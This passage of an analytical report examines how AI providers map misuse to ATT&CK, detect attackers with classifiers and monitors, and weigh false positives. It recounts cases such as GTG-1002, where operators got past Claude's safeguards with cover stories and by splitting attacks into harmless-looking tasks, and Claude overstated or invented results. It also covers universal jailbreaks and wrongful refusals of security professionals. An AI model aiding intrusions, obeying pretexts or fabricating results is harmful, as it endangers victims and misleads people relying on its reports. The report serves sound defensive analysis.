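Guru and colleagues do not report whether two analysts would have assigned the same techniques to the same account. Other researchers have tested such agreement on published reports of cyberattacks, usually with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

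In an invented example, two analysts read the same 100 sentences and look for phishing. Each labels 10 sentences as phishing, but only 7 are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 sentences, counting the 87 that neither labelled. Given how rarely they use the label, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance (12) divided by the largest possible improvement (18), or 0.67. Researchers conventionally call this "substantial" agreement, yet the analysts agreed on only 7 of the 13 sentences that either of them labelled.

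Real results are close to this. In *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 on 150 reports after passing a test, receiving a 20-page guide and practising on pilot reports. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reached 0.68 across 114 techniques after reviewing 981 sentences in categories where they had disagreed too often. Even then, 49 of the 114 techniques fell short of the researchers' standard of 0.7.

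People don't seem to agree much more when checking existing labels than when choosing labels from hundreds of entries, though checking should be easier. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether 147 existing labels were correct and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.67.

These averages can hide a more basic disagreement over what to label at all. *CTI-HAL* (2025) describes a report on a suspected Russian phishing campaign for which one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19. Only 11 of them matched up, and the two annotators agreed on 8 of those. The agreement score for this report was 0.67 on a scale similar to kappa, but the score presumably covers only the 11 that matched.

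Cheng and colleagues found three common causes of disagreement. Some sentences describe two actions, some only imply a technique, and some make the attacker's goal clear but not the method. All three are likely to occur in summaries of chatbot conversations. An example of the third is a user asking how to get data out of a network without specifying a method.

It's hard to know whether Anthropic's analysts did better or worse than these annotators. The analysts used sub-techniques, which both Cheng and Ryan left out, and finer categories give people more ways to disagree. But an analyst who knows ATT&CK may write a summary in terms that are easy to map, whereas public reports are written for other readers.

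Two companies may also use the same label for different behaviours. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) studied the detection rules in commercial security products and found that two products can both cover a technique without covering the same real threats.

### How well models do it

The study doesn't specify who assigned the techniques, but Claude graded technical skill, so it may have assigned some of the techniques too. Researchers usually measure models on this task with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the model finds).

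Ryan and colleagues tested seven openly available models on single sentences, and the best reached an F1 of only 0.22. A model that could look up MITRE's definitions reached 0.32. Many of the mistakes came from matching words instead of meaning. For example, one report said an attacker "staged" ransomware on several computers, meaning copied it there. A model labeled this Data Staged, the technique of gathering stolen data before taking it out.

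Larger commercial models do better, particularly when they have the whole report and their answers are checked. Cheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 entire reports and got an F1 of 0.65 with a single prompt. They then built a system in which the model proposes techniques and checks each one against the evidence and MITRE's definition, which raised the score to 0.71. Precision was 65% and recall 80%, so on average about a third of the labels were wrong and a fifth of the correct ones were missing. GPT-4o, an older model, reached 0.87 in the same system, which suggests that the procedure can matter as much as the model.

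Results also vary with the attack. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), the best automated methods reached an F1 of 0.79 for the SolarWinds attack but only 0.55 for the XZ Utils attack. Both attacks involved tampering with widely used software. Combining several reports on the same attack improved the scores by about 26%. Anthropic had one summary per account, although its analysts could presumably go back to the original conversations.

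Newer models may be more accurate than any of these, but errors on this scale would affect some of Anthropic's numbers much more than others. Malware development is so common that a few dozen wrong labels would make little difference to its total. Lateral movement is rare, so if the mapping wrongly assigned it to 2% of the accounts that didn't involve it, about 16 of the 54 accounts with that label would be mistakes. Those 16 would probably have ordinary risk scores and pull the average down, so the real link between lateral movement and risk could be stronger than the study reports. The count of 482 different entries is the most sensitive to errors, because a single wrong label can add one.

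### Verizon's reading of the same data

Verizon reached a calmer conclusion than Anthropic did. It worked with Anthropic to analyze 793 of the actors and found a median of about 15 techniques per actor, with as many as 40 or 50 in extreme cases. Because Verizon used Anthropic's labels and risk ratings, its analysis isn't an independent check on them. It did add a test of whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things.

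For each technique in the data, Verizon counted the malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using it. The median was 55, so AI mostly helped with methods that attackers already had many tools for. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none, such as tampering with the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system starts. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect, but added that this conclusion might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

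The test could easily miss something new. As Verizon points out, every observation had to fit an existing ATT&CK entry, so a completely new technique could not appear. The test would also miss a new version of an old technique. If Claude helped someone invent a way of disguising code that no security product could recognise, the account would still be labelled with obfuscation, just like accounts that used known methods.

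Verizon also compared what the banned users asked for with what happened in real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. In Verizon's data on more than 22,000 breaches, attackers got in by phishing in 16% of cases, the same as the year before, while exploitation rose from 20% to 31%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, even if it helps attackers write better emails. It finds the interest in exploits more worrying, because a growing share of breaches start that way.

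This is a reasonable guess, but one set of figures counts requests for help, including those that never led to a break-in, while the other counts only successful break-ins. Phishing could also become more successful without causing a larger share of breaches, if other methods grew just as fast. The breach data runs from November 2024 to October 2025 and the account data from March 2025 to February 2026, so they overlap by only eight months. Both datasets are anonymised, so Verizon could not check whether any of the 793 actors was behind any of the breaches.

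## Autonomous operation and what a list of techniques leaves out

Every observation in Anthropic's study of banned accounts fitted an existing ATT&CK entry, but Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous behaviour they saw, which they call orchestration, has no entry of its own. In orchestration, an AI agent chooses, sequences and carries out many steps of an attack with little human direction.

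An attacker who only asks a model for advice still carries out the attack. The model might suggest three ways to find the computers that hold a company's customer records, but the attacker picks one, types the commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. In orchestration, the agent does all of this itself, using each result to choose its next step.

Ordinary scripts can also run without supervision, but their authors decide the steps in advance. A script that tries a stolen password on 200 computers will work through the list and stop. If an agent given the same list finds that the 40th computer is a backup server, it might abandon the list and search that server for copies of customer records.

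An attack can therefore run without people and still not involve orchestration. Anthropic's most autonomous examples include scheduled jobs that renewed access tokens stolen by the Russian group GTG-20006. Once someone has written such a job, it may not need a model.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of orchestration is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

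The group built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to existing security-testing tools. The framework divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a system or checking a login, and gave them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
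|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several organisations' systems at once and looked for weaknesses | Very little |
| Break-in | Wrote and tested the code for exploiting a weakness | Whether to go ahead |
| Moving through the network | Collected login credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, particularly on sensitive systems |
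| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Wrote detailed notes that let another operator take over | Apparently, whether to pass the access to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, and a person spent two to ten minutes on it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second.

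Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but the share depends on what one counts. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work in those two examples. If one counted only the decisions to choose a target, attack it and take its data, the human share would be 100%.

Ordinary software may also have handled some of the orchestration. The group's own code tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. But Guru and colleagues report that Claude chose what to examine next and adapted when it came across systems the group had not anticipated.

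Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. In 2025 Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, although people still reviewed the results.

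The operators' cover story worked for a while, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

#### Doubts about the account

Some security commentators were sceptical because Anthropic published no indicators or sample commands that other companies could check against their own networks. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. It based the 80–90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain the calculation.

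The June 2026 study answered some of these objections. It named several techniques, described the kinds of systems Claude had entered and reported that the group prepared tens of thousands of internal records for theft, but it did not add the missing indicators.

MITRE added the operation to ATT&CK v19 as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that both of MITRE's references are Anthropic's own publications, so the attribution and the estimate of Claude's share still depend on Anthropic's account. However, Anthropic published indicators for several later operations in September 2026, so outsiders can check those more easily.

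#### An ordinary profile and a maximum score

By Anthropic's count, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics at the time. Dozens of accounts with medium risk scores had similar profiles, but GTG-1002 scored 100 out of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group used an agent to link the techniques together.

The score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the published version of ARiES has no separate component for orchestration. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies with a coding agent could score very highly even if a person chose every command. The case shows that counting techniques can miss a dangerous operation, but not how much of the danger came from orchestration.

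### One operator and nine Mexican government bodies

Evidence of a second case came from outside the AI companies. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes an intrusion by one person who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* reports that the attacker accessed about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone.

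The security company Gambit discovered the attack when it found the attacker's conversations with Claude openly accessible online. Gambit delayed its full report until 10 April 2026 to give the affected organisations more time to respond. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and said its latest model was better at detecting misuse.

The attacker used a cover story similar to GTG-1002's, presenting the requests as work for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws.

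Gambit found that AI-assisted workflows generated about 75% of the remote command activity. Anthropic's similar figure for GTG-1002 is an estimated share of all the tactical work, so the two aren't directly comparable. "AI-assisted" could also include commands that the attacker requested one at a time, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether the attacker delegated whole stages of the intrusion to an agent or worked quickly with two capable assistants.

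As with the dating apps, each provider could see only its own part of the operation. If the attacker used one model to find passwords and the other to sort stolen files, each provider's list of the attacker's techniques would be incomplete.

### Thirty AI companies in four days

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a single actor that used both human-directed and autonomous methods. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor seeking money, attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies before turning to the AI industry.

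An analyst could easily give the following two workflows the same ATT&CK labels, even though a person had much less control over the second. In the first, which Anthropic calls "human-directed", the operator set the scope for each target, and several agents looked for weaknesses and tested them. The workflow rechecked their findings, added the useful ones to a report and moved on to the next target. In the second, agents looked for weaknesses in live web applications and exploited them without supervision.

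After GTG-50020 broke into one AI vendor, it attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It reused the approach that had already worked, with slight changes for each company. GTG-1002 had targeted about the same number of organisations, but the similar totals are little evidence of how the two operations worked.

Despite its speed, GTG-50020 failed to get what it wanted most, access to an unreleased Claude model, after trying more than a dozen approaches. It did steal the vendor's access keys for several AI providers and automatically switched its own attacks to those keys. A provider looking at account details would have attributed the new requests to the vendor.

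### Two operations with the same labels

In an invented example, two operations steal the same customer database from a Belgian furniture company. A person carries out one, occasionally asking a model for help, and an agent carries out most of the other. An analyst gives both operations the same six ATT&CK labels: Vulnerability Scanning, Exploit Public-Facing Application, Network Service Discovery, Credentials In Files, Valid Accounts and Databases.

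| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first scan to theft | 19 days | 5 hours |
| Order | Finds a password on day 4 and first uses it on day 11 | Tries each new password immediately, then searches whatever it opens, 11 times in a row |
| Decisions | The person chooses every step | A supervisor approves the break-in and the theft, and the agent chooses everything else |
| A failed login | The person gives up for the night and tries another computer the next day | The agent tries 60 alternatives in four minutes, then reports a success that never happened |

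The difference in timing could determine whether the company loses its data. If its security staff noticed the human intruder on day 5, they would have six days to change the password before anyone used it. But if they reviewed alerts only once a day, the agent could finish before they looked.

The order also matters to anyone trying to stop the attack. The agent searched the network again after every successful login, so blocking one login might have interrupted that cycle early. The agent's list contains Network Service Discovery only once, so it doesn't show the cycle or where it would have been easiest to break.

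The six labels also don't show which attempts worked. Someone who relies on the agent's own summary might record a successful login when the company's logs show that it failed. This is a problem in cases like GTG-1002, where the model wrote much of the record of the attack and sometimes made up results.

A provider could see much of the agent's operation in its logs, including the time and result of each command and any request for approval. If the provider kept only the labels, the two operations would look identical. Keeping the times would help, but speed alone wouldn't prove orchestration, because an ordinary script can also try 60 passwords in four minutes. The provider would need to see whether the model chose a new approach after reading the results.

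### Recording the same behaviour under existing techniques

MITRE records AI-assisted campaigns with its ordinary techniques and describes the use of AI in the notes. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for GTG-1002, and 23 of the notes mention Claude Code. Only one of the 26, obtaining access to an AI tool, depends on AI.

Defenders can therefore keep using their existing detection rules. Research described in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) supports this, finding that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced. Anthropic likewise reported in September that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique.

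The drawback is that an analyst can't easily search or count the information in the notes. For example, MITRE's note on automated collection mentions that Claude worked without human direction, and a note on exfiltration mentions human approval. An analyst who compared only the technique identifiers would miss both details.

MITRE also lists the techniques alphabetically, so Account Discovery comes before Active Scanning, even though the group could search a network's user accounts only after getting into it. The machine-readable version, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists technique identifiers with comments and display colours but gives no times.

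Anthropic counted 30 techniques, while MITRE lists 26. Anthropic mentioned three that are missing from MITRE's list: using remote services, exploiting them, and archiving collected data. MITRE also lists no technique under lateral movement, the strongest marker of risk in Anthropic's study, although lateral movement appears in the campaign's description. MITRE says its campaign pages cover only techniques available in public reports, so the attacker may have used techniques that are not listed.

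### Adding categories for agents

Anthropic wants ATT&CK to add categories that span existing techniques and describe how an agent links them. Guru and colleagues mention orchestrating a whole attack, deciding in real time to change course, and operating without human intervention. With these categories, an analyst could record that an agent stole credentials and used them to choose its next target, without creating an AI version of every technique.

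Such categories would make cases like GTG-1002 much easier to find and compare, but they would need careful definitions. A strict reading of "no human intervention" would exclude GTG-1002, because people approved several important steps. Guru and colleagues also name autonomous target selection as a behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous actors. In GTG-1002, people chose the organisations and Claude chose systems within their networks, so the label would fit only if "target" could mean an individual system.

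Analysts would also need a rule for how much human direction an operation can have and still count as autonomous. Ten approvals in an hour might mean that a person is supervising closely, or that they are approving requests without reading them. Two providers could disagree about the same operation, as OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about reconnaissance. Recording the number and type of approvals would be more informative than a yes-or-no label for autonomy.

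Victims would often be unable to use the categories, because a company can measure how quickly an intruder moves but usually can't tell whether a model or a person chose the next command. The categories may therefore be a poor fit for a catalogue that MITRE builds mainly for network defenders, even if they would be useful to providers.

Anthropic is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps by themselves, decide where to move next or use outside tools. It can test these methods on its own logs without waiting for agreement, even if MITRE never assigns identifiers to the behaviors. Other providers would still need shared definitions to compare their results.

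### Recording the sequence

Attack Flow, a format from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, represents the order of actions more directly. An analyst draws an attack as a series of connected actions, each of which can have an ATT&CK identifier and start and end times. The diagram can also branch, for example to show what happened after a login succeeded or failed.

For the furniture company, an Attack Flow diagram would show the week between finding and using the password in one operation, and the repeated cycle of logins and searches in the other. It wouldn't show who made the decisions unless an analyst added that in a description, and different analysts might describe it differently.

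The format also needs detailed evidence. A provider has a good record of an agent's commands, but it may have only a few questions from a person who works mostly without AI, so its diagram of that person's operation could have large gaps. If an agent makes thousands of requests, however, a diagram with a separate box for each one would be unreadable. Analysts would have to group the actions and might lose some of the failures and changes of direction they wanted to record.

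Attack Flow would work best alongside ATT&CK, with a few extra details about control. For a break-in by GTG-1002, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Before this step | The agent found and tested a weakness |
| Who proposed it | The agent |
| Who approved it | A person |
| Time for the whole sequence | 1–4 hours for the agent, 2–10 minutes for the person |
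| Result | The agent gained access |
| After this step | The agent searched for internal services |

This would be more useful to another provider than a single "orchestration" label, because it shows what the agent did and where a person intervened. It would take longer to complete, so providers might reasonably reserve it for serious cases. For the hundreds of other accounts, they could keep the technique labels and add a few details, such as whether the model gave advice or ran the commands.

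### What changed in ATT&CK v20

MITRE released ATT&CK v20 four months after Anthropic complained that the framework had no identifiers for orchestration. The release partly addresses the complaint. It adds AI-enabled techniques and records the Mexican breach as a campaign, so analysts now have a second major case to compare with GTG-1002.

The release notes don't include the cross-cutting categories Anthropic wanted. ATT&CK has 15 tactics, as it did in v19, and MITRE still organises attacks mainly by tactics and techniques. MITRE calls the Mexican case "AI-assisted" and GTG-1002 "AI-orchestrated", which suggests that the agent's role differed, but it uses these terms as descriptions and doesn't define them as categories.

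Adding agent use to the list of techniques would be an improvement if analysts applied the label consistently. It would distinguish the two operations against the furniture company, since only one would receive it. But the company would still need the order and times of the attacker's actions to know whether its staff could have changed the password before the attacker used it.

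## Whether behaviour separates attackers from legitimate users

A provider that searches its customers' conversations for attackers' behaviour will also find people who do the same things for good reasons, since security staff and intruders ask for much the same help. Because attackers are a tiny share of customers, even a low rate of false alarms can flag more legitimate users than attackers. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts couldn't show how many legitimate users such a search would flag, because it had no legitimate accounts for comparison.

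### From label to detector

In Process Injection, a technique listed in ATT&CK, an attacker runs malicious code inside a legitimate program. To detect requests for it, a provider first needs examples. These might include conversations from banned accounts, invented conversations that cover variations nobody has tried yet, and harmless but similar requests, such as a student asking how the technique works. Without the harmless examples, a detector might learn to flag every question about how Windows manages memory.

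The provider can use the examples to train a classifier, a model that reads a request or an answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. It can also train a probe, which learns which patterns in the main model's internal activity accompany harmful answers. Because a probe checks for these patterns while the main model writes, it can react before the answer is finished. The patterns differ between models, so the provider has to train new probes for each one.

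OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company combines these parts to detect misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry:

1. In the two larger models, Sol and Terra, probes look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If they find any, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check reads it.
2. A fast classifier checks every conversation to see whether it concerns one of the sensitive subjects.
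3. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner decides which part of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the riskiest kinds.
4. An account that reaches a set level of risk may go to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person.

The third step does use a taxonomy to detect misuse, but it is OpenAI's own, and its purpose is to decide what to block. Anthropic has published more detail about the categories behind its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5:

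| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware, disguising code, taking stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Researching systems or people from public sources, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
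| Benign | Secure coding, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Anthropic sorts requests mainly by how much they could help attackers compared with defenders, so its categories don't correspond to ATT&CK's tactics. Asking a model about a company's staff, which MITRE lists as T1682, would usually be low-risk dual use. Anthropic classes disguising code as prohibited, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion techniques too. Fraud that involves no hacking, such as a romance scam, is outside the scope of these classifiers.

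### One attacker in a thousand accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 accounts the detector flags are malicious, a precision of about 8.7%.

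If the detector found all 1,000 attackers, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 49%, even if the detector still missed 50 attackers.

A low error rate per conversation can also become a high error rate per account. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, and the provider marks an account after a single flag. Someone with 100 conversations has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and someone with 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. Waiting for a second flag would reduce the heavier user's risk to about 0.5%, but only if the mistakes are random. A customer who analyses malware for a living would probably set off the detector repeatedly, for the same reason each time.

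Rare behaviour is hard to measure for similar reasons. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it answer messages from past conversations to estimate how often it would break the company's content rules. OpenAI estimated about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, but warned that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for behaviour this uncommon.

### A second signal

A second signal can greatly improve precision. Suppose the provider adds another check that also catches 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If the two checks' errors are independent, about 903 malicious accounts and 100 legitimate ones will trigger both. Flagging only those accounts raises precision from 8.7% to 90%, but misses another 47 or so attackers.

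Before any check, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 999. A malicious account is 95 times as likely as a legitimate one to be flagged (95% divided by 1%), so the first flag raises the odds to 95 to 999. A second independent flag multiplies them by 95 again, to 9,025 to 999, or about 9 to 1.

Much of this benefit disappears if the two checks tend to flag the same legitimate customers. The table also assumes that the second check catches 95% of the attackers the first one flagged.

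| Share of the first check's false positives that the second also flags | Legitimate accounts with both flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 999 | 47% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 15% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 8% |

Signals are likely to overlap when they come from the same conversations. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, might trigger three checks by doing her job: a classifier when she asks for an exploit, a probe when the model starts writing it, and a limit on flagged requests because she does this every day.

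OpenAI trains its models to handle dangerous biology requests, and it keeps this training separate from that of its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This could stop one training mistake from affecting both, but the tester's requests would still look just as much like an intruder's.

OpenAI's test results suggest that the overlap can be large, at least for the cases its monitor misses. The system card gives the monitor's recall (the share of harmful examples it caught) for prompts, for the model's answers and overall. The last column shows what the overall recall would be if a catch by either check were enough and the two checks' misses were independent.

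| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the results. If a flag from either check was enough to count an example as detected, checking prompts as well as answers raised the detection rate in cybersecurity by less than one percentage point over checking answers alone, presumably because both checks missed mostly the same examples. Their false alarms may overlap more or less than their misses do.

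### What the published figures measure

These recall figures don't measure what share of real attackers OpenAI catches, because the company used deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations and invented conversations. OpenAI also didn't report a false-positive rate for the monitor, so nobody outside the company can work out the monitor's precision.

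Without that rate, it's also hard to interpret OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Some of the extra blocks must have stopped attackers, but OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Attackers can also change their wording until a detector misses them. In every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past the safeguards for many different cyber requests. The institute's testers often needed only hours, but unlike real attackers, they could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

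The closest published measure to a false-positive rate comes from biology, where OpenAI tests how often its models refuse harmless questions about advanced biology and how often they respond safely to the most dangerous ones. The figures for the GPT-6 models come from OpenAI's later system card.

| Model | Safe response to severe prompts | Wrongly refused benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 30.4% |
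| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI almost eliminated wrongful refusals and lost less than two percentage points of safety. Better training can therefore reduce false positives without letting much more harm through. GPT-6 Sol was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on severe prompts but wrongly refused about three times as many harmless ones.

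These results cover only the models' own refusals, without the monitors, and a single question is much easier to judge than an account. Biology may also be easier than hacking, because few people have a legitimate reason to make a virus more dangerous, whereas writing exploits is a normal part of many security jobs.

### The same request from a defender

Security professionals have already run into these safeguards. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code blocked one of his requests for breaking Anthropic's rules on cyber content. He applied to Anthropic's programme for verified professionals, and a few days later the company approved him for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" because it now knew more about him.

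AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports a similar block during research on a worm that searched for files belonging to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The author wanted to know which files the worm looked for, how it encoded the data and where the data went. Someone building such a worm might ask the same questions.

Anthropic classes taking malware apart as benign in its categories for Fable 5, but warns users of its generally available models that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. This is partly deliberate. To avoid missing dangerous requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests that look similar, which it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives in return for fewer misses.

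In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, having a defensive purpose did little to help an unverified user. On a set of defensive tasks, some of which OpenAI reserves for verified customers, the safeguards blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming. They also blocked 85% to 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity, depending on the software Astra worked through. Many of these blocks were correct under OpenAI's policy, but they would still have stopped an unverified tester who had a client's written permission.

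A provider could ask users why they want information, but attackers lie. In one of Microsoft's examples of a prompt for getting past safeguards, the user claims to be a cybersecurity student and asks how reverse proxies work. A reverse proxy is a server that passes on traffic for another server. Attackers can use one to hide the servers they control, but real students also ask how reverse proxies work.

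Even a user with a real record of legitimate work may be an attacker. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. If the claim was true, this person could have given a provider evidence of responsible security research when asked.

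### A list of Greek names

Some attackers never need to ask a model about hacking. The North Korean fake IT workers whom Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet use AI much as other employees do. They ask models to summarise the skills in job advertisements, translate messages from colleagues and write code for their employers. Microsoft's sample prompts include a request for help answering an email, as well as the request for 100 Greek names for false identities.

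A detector that flagged requests for help with email would flag a large share of office workers. When someone holds a job under a false identity, the harm comes from the deception and from what happens to the salary and the employer's data, none of which appears in the request. An investigator who labels the prompt "social engineering" is relying on information from elsewhere, so another provider couldn't use the label to find similar workers from their prompts.

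Several requests together might reveal more. In an invented example, someone using one account asks for a list of names, picks one for a résumé, requests a second résumé with the same work history under another name, and then uses the model to answer emails from managers at two companies under the two names. The conflicting identities are much more suspicious than any single request.

Even so, the chance that the user is an attacker may be low. Suppose the account shows five behaviours, each four times as common among fake IT workers as among other users. If the behaviours are independent, together they multiply the odds that the user is a fake IT worker by 4⁵, or 1,024. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a fake IT worker, this evidence would raise the chance to about 50%. But fake IT workers are only one kind of malicious user, and if they make up one account in 100,000, the same evidence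 leaves only about a 1% chance. The behaviours may also not be independent, since a careers adviser who edits résumés for many clients could show several of them for that one innocent reason.

Some of the best evidence is outside the provider's records. Microsoft found the same AI-generated photograph, slightly altered, on résumés for different people. It also reported that workers used an app called Faceswap to put their faces into stolen identity documents and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. A recruiter might notice these things, but the provider whose model answered the emails would not.

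#### Looking across requests

Providers look for patterns across requests. OpenAI had automated systems for this in GPT-5.6, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving monitors more context for high-risk users. That could help catch a hacker who divides an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did. It would help less with the fake IT worker, who may never ask for anything that makes the account seem high-risk.

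A long operation should also give a provider more chances to detect misuse. OpenAI argues that serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn will soon find the work slow and expensive. A detector with a 5% chance of recognising each harmful request would have a 92% chance of catching at least one in 50, if the chances were independent.

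This assumes that each request contains some sign of harm. If the attacker has divided the work well, each request may be identical to one that a legitimate user would make, so the provider has to judge the requests together. The chances of detecting each request are also unlikely to be independent, because wording that gets past the detector once will probably get past it again.

### Which labels separate best

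A useful label must be much more common among attackers than among legitimate users. Guru and colleagues found that the most common tactics, such as defence evasion, and familiar techniques, such as spearphishing, appeared about equally often among Anthropic's highest-risk and lowest-risk banned users. Lateral movement distinguished the highest-risk users much better, but only from other attackers.

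Suppose the 1,000 malicious accounts in the earlier example use techniques as often as Anthropic's banned accounts did. The shares of legitimate users in this table are invented, because no one has published the real ones.

| Label | Malicious accounts | Legitimate accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising code or data | 647 | 19,980 (2%) | 3.1% |
| Lateral movement | 65 | 500 (0.05%) | 11.5% |

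The label for lateral movement looks nearly four times as precise as the label for disguising code, but this advantage depends entirely on the shares invented for this example. If 0.2% of legitimate users did authorised work involving lateral movement, about 2,000 would receive the label, and its precision would fall to around 3%, no better than the other label's. Anthropic classes lateral movement as high-risk dual use because it is normal in an authorised security test.

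The label would also miss most attackers, even if a provider could detect lateral movement perfectly, because only 6.5% of the banned accounts involved it. Most of the banned users were preparing attacks, and a provider that waited for them to enter a network might never see them do it.

Attacks can also move too quickly for human review. In one intrusion that Anthropic attributes to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a human review the next morning would have come too late. Anthropic now blocks some activity automatically as it happens, but this leaves no time to ask whether the user had permission.

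Detecting an attack during preparation gives a provider more time to respond but weaker evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to use common techniques to decide which accounts deserve more automated checking, and to immediately block only requests with few innocent explanations. For example, a provider could immediately block a request for ransomware that encrypts a hospital's files, but block a question about how to connect to another computer with a password only if other evidence suggests that the password is stolen.

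### Verified access

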